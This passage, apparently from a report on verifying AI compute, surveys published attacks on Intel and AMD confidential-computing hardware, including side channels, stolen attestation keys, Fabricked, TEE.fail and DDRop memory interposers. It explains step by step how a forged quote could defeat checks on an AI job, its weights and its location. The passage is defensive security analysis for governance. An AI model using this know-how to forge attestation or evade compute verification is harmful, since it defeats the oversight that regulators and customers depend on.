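*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a different defence, a proof that the machine belongs to an organisation that can prevent physical attacks. This would block diversion to a machine in an attacker's basement and make it harder to steal a session key physically. It wouldn't stop a key from leaking through a software flaw, and it would do little for an authority that distrusts the owner.

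Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake, with the server sending a quote tied to the final keys. The encrypted connection is already open at that point, so the client has to wait for the check before sending anything sensitive. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to existing applications or TLS libraries.

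The claims document in the worked example needs the same correction if the client will send secrets over the connection. After the handshake, both ends can derive a 32-byte value from the connection's final secrets, and the guest can add it to the document as a seventh entry, "session". A relay uses two connections with different secrets, so the client's value wouldn't match the one in the document. The document grows from 450 to 527 bytes, and its hash still fits in report data.

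## Side channels and attacks by the host's software

The nine checks in the verifier's procedure assume that the host can't read or change the guest's memory. Researchers have repeatedly broken that assumption with software alone, using only the control that an operator already has over its own server. The effect on the quote depends on what the attacker gets:

| What the attacker gets | What happens to the quote |
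|---|---|
| Model weights or prompts | It stays true |
| The guest's session key | It stays true, but the attacker can sign location replies and receipts in the guest's name |
| Control over the recorded measurement | Genuine hardware signs a false statement |
| The attestation key | The attacker can sign any statement, on any computer |

Losing the session key defeats the timed location test, because the test locates only the key. The quote still passes every check, so the loss looks like an ordinary data leak.

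### Patterns in encrypted memory

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals protected data. Encrypted memory can be one. The processor has to read and write small blocks in any order, so it encrypts each block separately, and the result depends only on the value and its address:

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m, with m = T(a)

Here v is the value, a is the address, T turns the address into a mask m, and P is the cipher. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 in each bit position where two numbers differ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the mask is 0101 and the guest writes 0011. Then v ⊕ m is 0110. If P turns that into 1001, applying the mask again gives 1100, which is what the host sees in memory. Writing 0011 to the same address again produces 1100 again, and writing any other value there produces a different result. The host can't read the values, but it can tell whether two values written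 to the same address were equal.

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these repeats to copy neural networks protected by AMD's memory encryption. The host records which writes repeat while the model handles an input, and a second neural network, trained in advance, turns that record into a set of working weights. The attacker has to know the type of input the model takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number, but doesn't need to know the model's structure or send it any queries. One run was enough for a yes-or-no classifier, and a model with k classes took k runs. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, with 77% to 97% accuracy on test data.

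The copies do the same task as the original but don't match it number for number, so an owner who found one couldn't prove the theft by comparing hashes. The experiments covered classifiers and models that predict numbers. The figures don't directly apply to large language models, which do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, where the intermediate results don't pass through the CPU's encrypted memory.

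The same group's *CipherSteal* (2025) recovers a user's inputs to a protected model without knowing the model's structure or weights.

A copied model can also help an attacker damage the original. Yuan and colleagues describe using the copy to find the model's most important bits, then flipping those bits in the victim's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory. The model would then give nearly random answers, but the quote would still contain the hash of the undamaged file.

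AMD's newer processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, list it among AMD's fixes for this side channel. AMD's attestation report records whether the feature is on, so a verifier can require it. Ciphertext hiding doesn't stop a device wired to the memory bus from reading the encrypted memory.

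### Counters, timing and traffic

Processors count events such as branches and multiplications to help programmers tune their code. In *CounterSEVeillance* (2025), Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues had a hypervisor interrupt an SEV-SNP guest after every instruction and read these counters. The counts showed which way the guest's code went at each branch. They recovered a complete 4,096-bit RSA private key in less than eight minutes by watching the guest compute a single signature.

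A guest that signs location replies or receipts with a badly written library could lose its session key in this way. Constant-time code, which runs the same instructions whatever the key, removes most of the signal. But it still writes different values to memory, and an earlier attack, CipherLeaks, used ciphertext patterns to break constant-time code on AMD machines. A guest on AMD hardware therefore needs both constant-time code and ciphertext hiding. Shen and Qin report that AMD has also introduced counter virtualisation, which addresses leaks through the counters.

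Interrupting a program after every instruction also reveals how long each one takes. *DNN Latency Sequencing* uses these timings on SGX enclaves to extract a model's architecture (the number and types of its layers). The owner loses a trade secret, but the quote's claims about the job, weights and location remain true.

Some leaks come from network traffic rather than the processor. A chat service usually sends its answer one token at a time, and encryption hides the text of each token but not its length. An observer who sees packets carrying 3, 5 and 12 characters can rule out most sentences. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to guess answers from such sequences. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The attacker only has to watch the network, which the host can always do. Cloudflare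 and other providers responded by padding messages to hide token lengths. A job specification can require either padding or that the guest send each answer in one piece.

### Foreshadow and the first stolen attestation keys

Modern processors guess which instructions will be needed and start running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches, the small, fast memories beside each core. In a speculative execution attack, the attacker times later reads to work out what memory the discarded instructions accessed.

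Foreshadow, which Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues published in 2018, used this method to read SGX secrets from the fastest cache. The attack didn't require a flaw in the enclave's code, and it could work without control of the operating system. Its most serious target was Intel's quoting enclave, from which the researchers recovered the attestation key. They could then sign quotes for enclaves that had never run. Intel's scheme at the time deliberately hid which machine in a large group had signed a quote, so one stolen key also cast doubt on quotes from machines that hadn't been compromised.

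Intel changed its microcode, the low-level program built into the processor, to clear the cache whenever an enclave stops running, and it renewed the attestation keys. Each TDX quote now traces back to a certificate for one platform, so someone who steals a platform's key can forge quotes only for that platform.

Similar flaws still turn up. In 2025 a Google team reviewed the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential virtual machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities, including three speculative leaks that exposed the module's own memory. The review did not cover the quoting enclave.

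### A root secret that no update can replace

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that old firmware couldn't sign as new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed in its fuses, tiny switches that a manufacturer sets permanently. The chip hashes the seed repeatedly before giving the result to its firmware, and lower version numbers get more hashes:

seed(version) = Hash applied (255 − version) times to the root

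Firmware version 28 receives the root seed hashed 227 times, and version 3 receives it hashed 252 times. Version 28 can calculate version 3's seed by hashing its own 25 more times, but version 3 can't reverse the hash to get version 28's. An attacker who takes over old firmware therefore can't forge reports for newer firmware, as long as the root seed stays secret. The real design repeats this for several firmware layers.

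Shen and Qin extracted the root seed on AMD's EPYC 7003 series, code-named Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack combines two flaws. One is in the chip's permanent startup code and lets an attacker run their own program on the security processor under old firmware. The other is that the chip stops firmware from reading the seed but not from writing to the fuses that hold it. Shen and Qin found two ways to use these writes to recover the seed, one of which reveals one of its 256 bits with each restart.

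The attacker needs full control of the host, including the flash memory that holds the startup firmware, but no physical access. With the root seed, the attacker can sign a report for any firmware version, including one that AMD hasn't released. Using the signing keys issued to cloud providers doesn't prevent this, because the chip receives them through a channel that depends on the same seed.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the startup flaw a legacy issue that firmware has mitigated since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw in April 2026, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on the startup flaw. That answer doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the operator, because the startup code can't be changed and nothing stops the operator from reinstalling the old firmware. It might still satisfy an operator who fears outsiders.

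Requiring a minimum firmware version does not help here, because the forger chooses the version number. A verifier that distrusts the host should refuse all 7003-series processors, which it can recognise from AMD's certificates.

### Fabricked: a false measurement under a genuine signature

An attacker can also get a false quote without stealing a key. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) made a genuine AMD processor sign an approved measurement while it ran altered software. Their attacker needs no physical access to the machine but controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's startup firmware, both of which SEV-SNP is designed to treat as untrusted.

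The reverse map table, which SEV-SNP keeps in ordinary memory, records who may use each 4 KiB page. The hardware checks it to stop the host from writing to the guest's pages or to the table itself. When SEV-SNP starts, the security processor has to fill the table with safe initial values.

Those writes travel over Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routing rules and should then lock them, but the security processor didn't check that they were locked. Schlüter and colleagues left the rules unlocked and routed the security processor's writes to a destination with no device, so the fabric discarded them without an error. SEV-SNP reported a successful start, but the table still contained whatever the host had put there.

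In an attack by Schlüter and colleagues, the host could write to the page where the security processor keeps a guest's measurement. They started an approved guest and saved its measurement, then started an altered guest and replaced the altered guest's measurement with the saved one. They report a success rate of 100%. An altered guest can put any job, weights or location in its claims document and export its session key. Only the firmware version check can catch such a guest, and only once a fixed version exists.

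In another test, they turned on debugging after a guest had passed attestation. The security processor encrypts this setting, so each attempt to change it scrambled it, with an even chance of turning debugging on. In 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The host could then read and change all of the guest's memory, including the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU, so the GPU's own protection wouldn't keep the weights secret. A later quote might not reveal the change, because the host could presumably restore the original setting before the guest requested the quote.

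Schlüter and colleagues tested only the EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. AMD's bulletin on this flaw (CVE-2025-54510), *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), says it affects some Zen 5 products but also lists fixes for the older 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. A cautious verifier should require the fix on all of these processors. AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10, so a policy that reacts only to flaws rated "high" would have missed it. The rating counts no loss of confidentiality, although the researchers read a guest's memory.

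Other attacks have targeted the same part of AMD's design. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from a server maker, describes a flaw that let an administrator write to the reverse map table during initialisation on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. AMD disclosed the flaw in October 2025. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) changed the addresses of devices inside the processor and made the security processor write values that the attacker had chosen.

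None of this shows that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues studied AMD partly because Intel doesn't document its equivalent checks. In an earlier review of TDX, Google considered malicious startup firmware and found no weakness, but noted that missing specifications and source code made the evaluation difficult.

### Live migration on Intel TDX

Cloud providers use live migration to move running virtual machines between servers so that they can repair or update the hardware. Version 1.5 of the TDX module added live migration for confidential virtual machines. Together with support for nested virtual machines, this added 34,862 lines of code that every verifier has to trust.

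Swidowski and colleagues found that the host could use migration to take over a guest (CVE-2025-30513). The destination server imports the guest's fixed settings, including the one that forbids debugging, in several pieces. The TDX module checked each piece as it arrived but didn't check the complete set at the end. A host could interrupt the import, turn debugging on with a different command, and let the import continue. The module would then treat the guest as debuggable and give the host access to its memory.

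The guest could have passed attestation and received its secrets before this happened. The source and destination could be the same server. In that case, the host starts a migration, uses the debuggable copy to obtain the key that protects the transfer, and never finishes the migration. The host exports and reads the original guest's memory while that guest keeps running with debugging still off, and a fresh quote from the guest would look normal.

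Intel (2026) rates this flaw 8.4 out of 10. It affects TDX module versions up to 1.5.20 on some processors and up to 2.0.12 on others. Intel shipped fixes between September and December 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 10 February 2026. The fixed module blocks the other command once an import has begun. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

Only guests that permit migration were vulnerable. The ATTRIBUTES field in the quote shows this setting, so a verifier could have avoided the flaw without knowing about it by rejecting all such guests. A verifier who needs the location claim has to reject them anyway. If a customer allows migration, Swidowski and colleagues recommend checking the policy that determines which servers may receive the guest, because a careless policy could allow a guest to move from a patched server to a vulnerable one.

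According to Intel, an earlier joint review with Microsoft examined live migration and considered 29 attack vectors. More TDX flaws followed in August 2026. Intel disclosed a possible data leak on Xeon 6 processors, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-31356* (2026) describes another flaw that a malicious hypervisor could exploit.

### Firmware policy and revocation

The main defence against a known flaw is a minimum firmware version. For Fabricked, AMD's bulletin gives these minimums, converted here to decimal:

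| Processor series | Minimum SNP firmware version | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, with an extra mitigation bit | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

AMD numbers versions separately for each processor series. Version 5 is safe from Fabricked on a 9005 processor, while version 20 is vulnerable on a 9004, so a policy with one minimum version for all AMD machines would either accept vulnerable servers or reject safe ones. On the 7003 series, even a reported version of 29 is no evidence that a server is safe if its operator has extracted the root seed.

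Intel handles serious flaws through a process called TCB recovery. After disclosing one, it updates its reference data so that a verifier can tell when a quote comes from an outdated module. A verifier that keeps downloaded copies of this data until they expire could accept the old module for up to 30 more days.

If an attacker has stolen a signing key, the vendor has to revoke the key's certificate, because the attacker can use the key to forge quotes on any computer. Revocation works only if somebody knows which key leaked. An authority might notice the same platform identifier in two places at once, but not if the attacker uses the forged quotes sparingly.

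A guest that passed attestation in October 2025 may still be running on vulnerable firmware, with a session key that the verifier accepts. After each change to the policy, the verifier should stop accepting existing session keys and request a new quote with a new key from every guest. This doesn't help a model owner whose weights have already leaked.

No policy covers the time before anyone reports a flaw, and publication can come long after the report. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. AMD released the first fix 115 days later but didn't publish the bulletin until 14 April 2026, 254 days after the report. It still had no fix for the embedded 9005 processors on that date. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025) gives a shorter timeline for another flaw, which let administrators load malicious microcode. Google reported it on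 25 September 2024, AMD fixed it on 17 December, and the public learned of it on 3 February 2025. AMD says guests can confirm this fix through the attestation report.

Vendors delay publishing vulnerabilities so that operators can install the fix first. Schlüter and colleagues point out that in confidential computing the operator is a potential attacker, so telling operators first can mean warning an attacker before its victims. They told only AMD and left AMD to coordinate with the cloud providers.

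A verifier can shorten its exposure by requiring new firmware soon after release, without waiting for a bulletin explaining the reason. With a 30-day limit, it would have rejected vulnerable 9005 servers from 26 December 2025, 109 days before AMD published the flaw. However, honest operators have to update and restart their servers more often, and some will fail the check because their motherboard maker is late with the update.

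An auditor should also store the firmware version with every quote. When a vendor discloses a new flaw, the auditor can then list the past quotes that came from vulnerable machines. For Fabricked, the auditor could identify which quotes an operator could have falsified, but not which ones it did, because a falsified quote has the same measurement as an honest one and is signed just as validly.

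## Physical attacks on the memory bus

A processor exchanges data with its memory modules over wires called the memory bus. Anyone who can open a server can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the two and observe or disturb the traffic. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used cheap interposers to steal attestation keys and falsify measurements on Intel and AMD servers, despite memory encryption meant to make the traffic useless to an attacker. They exploited the lack of two protections that chip makers had dropped so that encryption could cover all of a large server's memory.

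### What server memory encryption leaves out

SGX originally ran on PCs and protected only a small region of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that the server version raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. In exchange, Intel made the encryption deterministic and dropped the protection against replay, in which an attacker makes the processor accept old data as current.

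Deterministic encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same value at the same address, and these repeats made HyperTheft possible. An interposer can see the repeats on the memory bus even when ciphertext hiding is on.

These repeats can reveal a signing key. To sign a message, a program picks a fresh secret number k and works through it a few bits at a time. Suppose it takes two bits at a time, looks up the matching entry in a table, and copies that entry to the same working address. Suppose also that an observer has learned which ciphertext goes with each pair of bits:

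| Bits of k | Ciphertext at the working address |
|---|---|
| 00 | 8c |
| 01 | 3f |
| 10 | d1 |
| 11 | 62 |

If the observer then sees d1, 3f, 62, 3f, the secret number is 10 01 11 01. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this.

With ECDSA, a common signature method, anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where h is the message's hash and n is a fixed public number:

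s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Rearranging gives the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

As a small example with invented values, let n = 23, h = 3, r = 4, k = 5 and the private key d = 7. The signer gets s = 20. An observer who knows k can recover d from this one signature. The observer calculates 20 × 5 − 3 = 97, which leaves 5 after division by 23. The inverse of 4 is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves 1. Multiplying 5 by 6 gives 30, which leaves 7, the private key.

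The other missing protection is freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads back the latest value written. Suppose a job specification allows 500 more answers, and the guest keeps the count in memory. After the next answer, the guest writes 499, but if an interposer discards that write, the memory still holds the ciphertext of 500, which decrypts correctly. The guest reads 500 and continues. The operator can repeat this indefinitely without decrypting anything.

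### Why the chip makers left it out

A processor can detect altered data by storing a short keyed checksum, called a message authentication code (MAC), with each block:

tag = MAC(key, address ‖ data)

This doesn't stop replay, because the old data and its old tag still match. The processor also has to include a counter that rises with every write:

tag = MAC(key, address ‖ counter ‖ data)

An attacker could replay the counter too, unless the processor protects it. The chip can't hold all the counters, so the processor can protect them with a tree like the hash tree for model weights and keep only the root on the chip.

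The tree grows with the memory. With 64-byte blocks and eight branches at each node, 512 MB needs 8 levels and 1 TB needs 12. The larger tree would fill about 140 GB, and a read might have to check several levels of it. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for lower-overhead memory protection, attributes the slowdown to these extra memory accesses. *SecScale* (2024) reports that Intel found it difficult to scale its original enclaves beyond 256 MB because the overheads outweighed the benefits. The language models described earlier need far more memory than that.

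### From DDR4 to DDR5

BadRAM, a 2024 attack, needed no interposer. It made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which is called aliasing, and broke SEV-SNP's attestation. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) puts the attack's cost at about $10 and says it requires one-time physical access to a memory module. Chip makers added startup checks for aliases.

Four interposer attacks followed. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory, and DDR5 is the current one.

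| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | Physical access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4, Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Stolen attestation key |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4, Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Reading and writing of SGX memory, false SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5, Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Stolen Intel platform key, stolen signing keys from AMD guests |
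| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5, Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | One brief visit | Forged TDX launch measurement |

The attacker in the TEE.fail and DDRop experiments also controls the host's software. The operator already has this control, but a burglar would have to compromise the software separately.

WireTap reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to extract an SGX attestation key and forge quotes that passed Intel's own verification library. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how they joined the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret seed that its members share, because Secret's software required only a valid quote to release it.

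Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with the traffic. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the new alias checks, and then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can then restore old ciphertext or move ciphertext elsewhere. According to Keysight (2025), this lets the attacker read and write arbitrary SGX memory in plain text and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their own attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity.

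### TEE.fail: a valid signature for work outside the TEE

TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5 and TDX. Earlier work had priced the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. TEE.fail used second-hand parts that cost less than $1,000, and argues that hobbyists could do the same.

Their target on Intel machines was the platform's key, which normally certifies the attestation key. Chuang and colleagues extracted it by observing a single signing operation, then used it to certify an attestation key of their own. The resulting chain has a valid signature at every step:

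Intel → stolen platform key → attacker's attestation key → false quote

The attacked machine had the status UpToDate, Intel's highest rating for firmware and settings, so requiring a minimum firmware version, which stops many software attacks, wouldn't have stopped this one. In one test, a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements still received that rating. A verifier would reject those measurements, but a forger could just as easily copy the approved ones.

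Chuang and colleagues also tested the attack on AI software built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX. They used two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both ran without any TEE protection but passed NVIDIA's attestation, because the researchers presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Only measured code in the guest ties a GPU to a virtual machine, and with a stolen key the researchers could claim that this code was running when it wasn't.

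Protecting the platform key better would not be enough. In a separate test that did not attack Intel's attestation software, Chuang and colleagues read a private key directly from Secret's enclave, which gave them the network's master key. An operator could use the same method to read a guest's session key or the key that decrypts model weights.

The AMD result is narrower. On a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding turned on, Chuang and colleagues extracted a guest's signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine. They don't report extracting AMD's attestation key, which belongs to the security processor. An AMD quote would therefore still be true after this attack, although the attacker could have the guest's session key.

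### DDRop: a false measurement without a stolen key

DDR5's redesigned commands made Battering RAM's aliasing impractical, but *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness in a different way. Its interposer makes the memory discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it, as in the example of the 500 answers. The parts cost $159 per board in a batch of ten, excluding labour and research. Unlike earlier DDR5 interposers, it works at the memory's full speed, so the owner of the data on the machine is less likely to notice a change.

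On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues discarded the writes that clear a new page table, which determines the memory a virtual machine can reach. The table kept entries they had prepared, so their own virtual machine could reach any address in memory. They then overwrote that virtual machine's launch measurement with that of an approved workload. When the altered virtual machine requested a report, Intel's genuine TDX module produced one with the false measurement.

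An attacker who forges that one field can falsify the rest, because the altered guest can extend the runtime registers with the approved digests in the approved order, and the host can write the expected job hash into MROWNERCONFIG.

They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode after launch. As with Fabricked, each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The host could then copy the guest's memory and restore the original settings, and the guest's attestation would look unchanged.

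The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim to be the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system with an interposer. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* notes that the effect on AMD was more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues could interfere with SEV-SNP guests, but they claim to have forged attestation only for TDX. DDRop's more limited effect on AMD is weak evidence that AMD's design is safer, because Battering RAM had already falsified SEV-SNP attestation on DDR4.

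### The vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD don't dispute these results, but say that physical attacks fall outside the protection they promise for their products. Intel points to a paper it published in 2021, which stated that its server encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against tampering or replay by an attacker with physical access. Intel therefore didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and names the 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says that AMD plans no mitigation.

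Verifiers can require a firmware fix for Fabricked, but TEE.fail has no such fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update can't change the encryption engine.

The researchers answer that customers buy confidential computing to protect data from the cloud provider, which has physical access to every machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker could install an interposer. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that let anyone join with a valid quote, wherever the machine is, so that members don't have to trust one another.

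Both sides describe the hardware accurately. The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the provider's guards but worries about its software or its other tenants. It gives an export-control authority little assurance, because the party the authority distrusts may own the building that houses the hardware.

### What the proposed defences cost or leave open

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity, an optional mode that adds a MAC to each block of memory. It is available on 5th generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel says this further protects against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. But it doesn't vary the ciphertext, so a passive interposer like TEE.fail's could still look for repeats. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that, against DDRop, it would protect other customers' virtual machines, which use different keys, but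 wouldn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own. Forging a measurement is the more serious attack on the three claims in a quote.

Checking for memory aliases at boot adds little overhead and needs no change to the memory. It stops BadRAM, which creates its aliases before the machine starts. It doesn't stop Battering RAM, which creates them after the check, as Shen and Qin also note, or detect an interposer that only records traffic, since that creates no aliases. Repeating the check while the machine runs might catch some active interposers, but an interposer could behave normally during each check.

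A lasting fix would need new hardware that provides freshness and encrypts the same value differently each time it is written. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for a terabyte of memory still needs research. De Meulemeester lists another option, which is to build the memory into the processor package so that there is no accessible bus. This limits the memory's size and makes it hard to upgrade. Some developers are working on open hardware whose signing key comes from tiny physical variations in the chip, which probing tends to destroy. That work will probably take years, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. None of these changes would protect servers already in use.

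The same essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that an interposer attack there would be hard to hide because several people would have to take part. These measures make a burglary unlikely, but they do less to stop an employee who needs 15 minutes with a server. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can work without leaving a trace. A board installed during delivery would already be in the server when the guards let it in.

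A government might be able to obtain a signing key without using an interposer or opening a server. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they ship. If they do, a government could demand the keys from them. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and require the recipient to keep the demand secret.

After TEE.fail, operators of TEE networks relied on lists of approved processors and evidence that a machine is in a known cloud. Every affected network that published a response already had such controls or added them. These controls restore some security but require trusting whoever maintains the list, which many of these networks had used TEEs to avoid.

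Running the same job at several independent operators is another way to check its result, since one honest operator is enough to expose a difference. Each extra run adds to the cost, and secret weights can leak from any operator that receives them. Matching results also don't show where the machines are.

### What a stolen key does to each claim

An operator that extracts an Intel platform key can use it to certify its own attestation key, then sign quotes on an ordinary computer for a job and model that need not exist. To claim that the contract-summarising job ran, the operator copies the approved launch measurement and registers from an honest quote and writes the job's hash in MROWNERCONFIG. To claim that the job used the approved weights, it puts their root hash in the claims document and uses the extension rule to calculate the matching value of RTMR3. It then adds the verifier's nonce,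 hashes the document and signs the quote.

The verifier's checks of the job and weights cannot detect a forged quote, because the forger chose every value in it. Receipts for individual answers fail too, because the forger can certify a receipt key that was never in a TEE and use it to sign answers from any model.

The forger can't choose the platform identifier, because it is in a certificate signed by Intel and the stolen key works only with that certificate. A registry of known machines therefore rejects a key taken from an unregistered server. But it accepts a key taken inside a registered site, even if the forger has since moved the key to another country.

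A delay test is weak for a different reason, because it locates only the session key, which the forger can generate on a small rented server near the landmark.

If the claimed site is in Frankfurt, the location checks give these results:

| Where the key came from | Where the forger uses it | Registry | Delay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered machine | Far from Frankfurt | Rejects it | Rejects it |
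| Unregistered machine | Near Frankfurt | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| Registered machine in Frankfurt | Far from Frankfurt | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Registered machine in Frankfurt | Near Frankfurt | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Using both tests helps against a thief who has only one of the registered key and the nearby computer needed to pass, but the owner of the Frankfurt site has both.

The owner can defeat a check of GPU identifiers against an inspected list by passing the verifier's nonce to a genuine GPU at the site, attaching its report to the forged quote and running the real work elsewhere. The forger can also defeat DCEA's link between the quote and a provider's TPM by writing the hash of a genuine cloud TPM's key in report data. A published list that pairs each processor with its TPM would expose a forgery signed with a key taken from another machine's processor, but not one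 signed with a key from the server that the TPM belongs to.

A stolen key also remains useful after the interposer is removed, so an inspector who opens the server the next day may find nothing wrong. If the site uses Intel's ownership endorsements, an inspectorate could limit how long a stolen key works by requiring a factory reset at every visit, because the reset makes the old endorsement useless. But the owner could extract the new key in another 15 minutes once the inspectors had left.

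DDRop gives an operator less freedom, because only the altered machine can produce the false quotes. The interposer also has to be in place when the measurement is falsified, so an inspector who arrives then could find it. But the altered guest can export its session key, and a computer near the landmark can use it to answer the delay test for as long as the verifier accepts that key.

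## Deciding what a valid quote may be relied on for

A quote can pass all nine of the verifier's checks and still be false, because the checks rest on assumptions about companies, factories and software that nobody can test remotely. How much that matters depends on who is relying on the quote and whom they suspect.

### What the checks take for granted

Every chain of certificates ends at a chip vendor. As Gloria Z points out, anyone able to certify a new key can forge quotes as easily as someone who has stolen one. The verifier therefore has to assume that the vendor generated the keys honestly, kept no copies and never certified a key for an outsider. Open hardware that derives its key from physical variations in the chip would leave the vendor no key to copy, but the vendor could still certify a key that belongs to no chip. An inspectorate could exclude such keys by listing every machine's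 public key on site and accepting no others. It would have to update the list often, because on AMD machines the signing key changes with the firmware version.

The verifier also assumes that the chip works as documented. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it infeasible to check the whole structure of a finished chip made with the most advanced process, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. Even inspecting the chip's interior might miss sabotage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites researchers who hid a flaw in a circuit by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without adding components or altering the layout. This made the flaw nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope. A vendor could let an auditor into its factory, but then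 everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

In a public cloud, the provider often controls part of the evidence. *SoK* compared the confidential virtual machines of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in March 2025 and found that customers had to trust the provider as well as the chip vendor in every case:

- On Microsoft's SEV-SNP machines, a closed-source layer sat between the guest and the processor. It requested the hardware report once, at launch, and gave out the stored copy, so a customer couldn't put a nonce in it. A claims document would have to go under the virtual TPM's signature instead.
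- Amazon published its virtual firmware, and outsiders could reproduce its measurement. But the measurement covered nothing else, and Amazon altered each customer's disk image with a closed-source tool before launch.
- Google's firmware was closed, so a customer could compare its hash only with a value from Google. On TDX, the same firmware also recorded the runtime measurements.

These services may have changed since this comparison. A customer can update it by asking who wrote each measured component and whether the guest gets its quote directly from the hardware.

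Finally, the measured code has to do what its reviewers think it does. Reviewers make mistakes, and they may not see all of the code because AI companies want to keep parts of their software secret. Gloria Z leaves open whether anyone can reliably judge a program's behaviour from an incomplete view of it.

### Who holds the machine

The same valid quote is worth different amounts to different users:

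| User | Who holds the machine | Who might collude with the vendor | Weakest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a reputable cloud | The provider | A government with legal power over the vendor and the provider | Job |
| Authority checking exported chips | The buyer, whom it suspects | The buyer, though it doesn't need the vendor's help | Location |
| State checking a rival's compliance | The rival | The government of the vendor's home country | Job |

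For a hospital that rents a cloud machine, a valid quote is good protection against other tenants and against administrators who can't open the server, but not against the provider itself. *SoK* mentions the US CLOUD Act, under which a government can make a provider hand over data wherever it is stored, and a provider that writes the guest's firmware could comply. The claim about the job is the weakest because the approved program runs on top of software that the customer can't inspect. The location claim also depends on the provider being honest, but the customer can check it roughly with a delay test. A quote is more suitable for companies that pool their data, since, as *SoK* notes, they often fear one another more than the provider.

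An export-control authority, by contrast, may trust the vendor but not the buyer. A buyer who extracts the key undermines the location claim, which the authority needs most. The alternative is physical inspection. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that inspectors could start immediately, by counting chips and setting up cameras to show that none leave. Remote checks are easier for the buyer to accept because they need no physical access and can reveal only a chip's general location.

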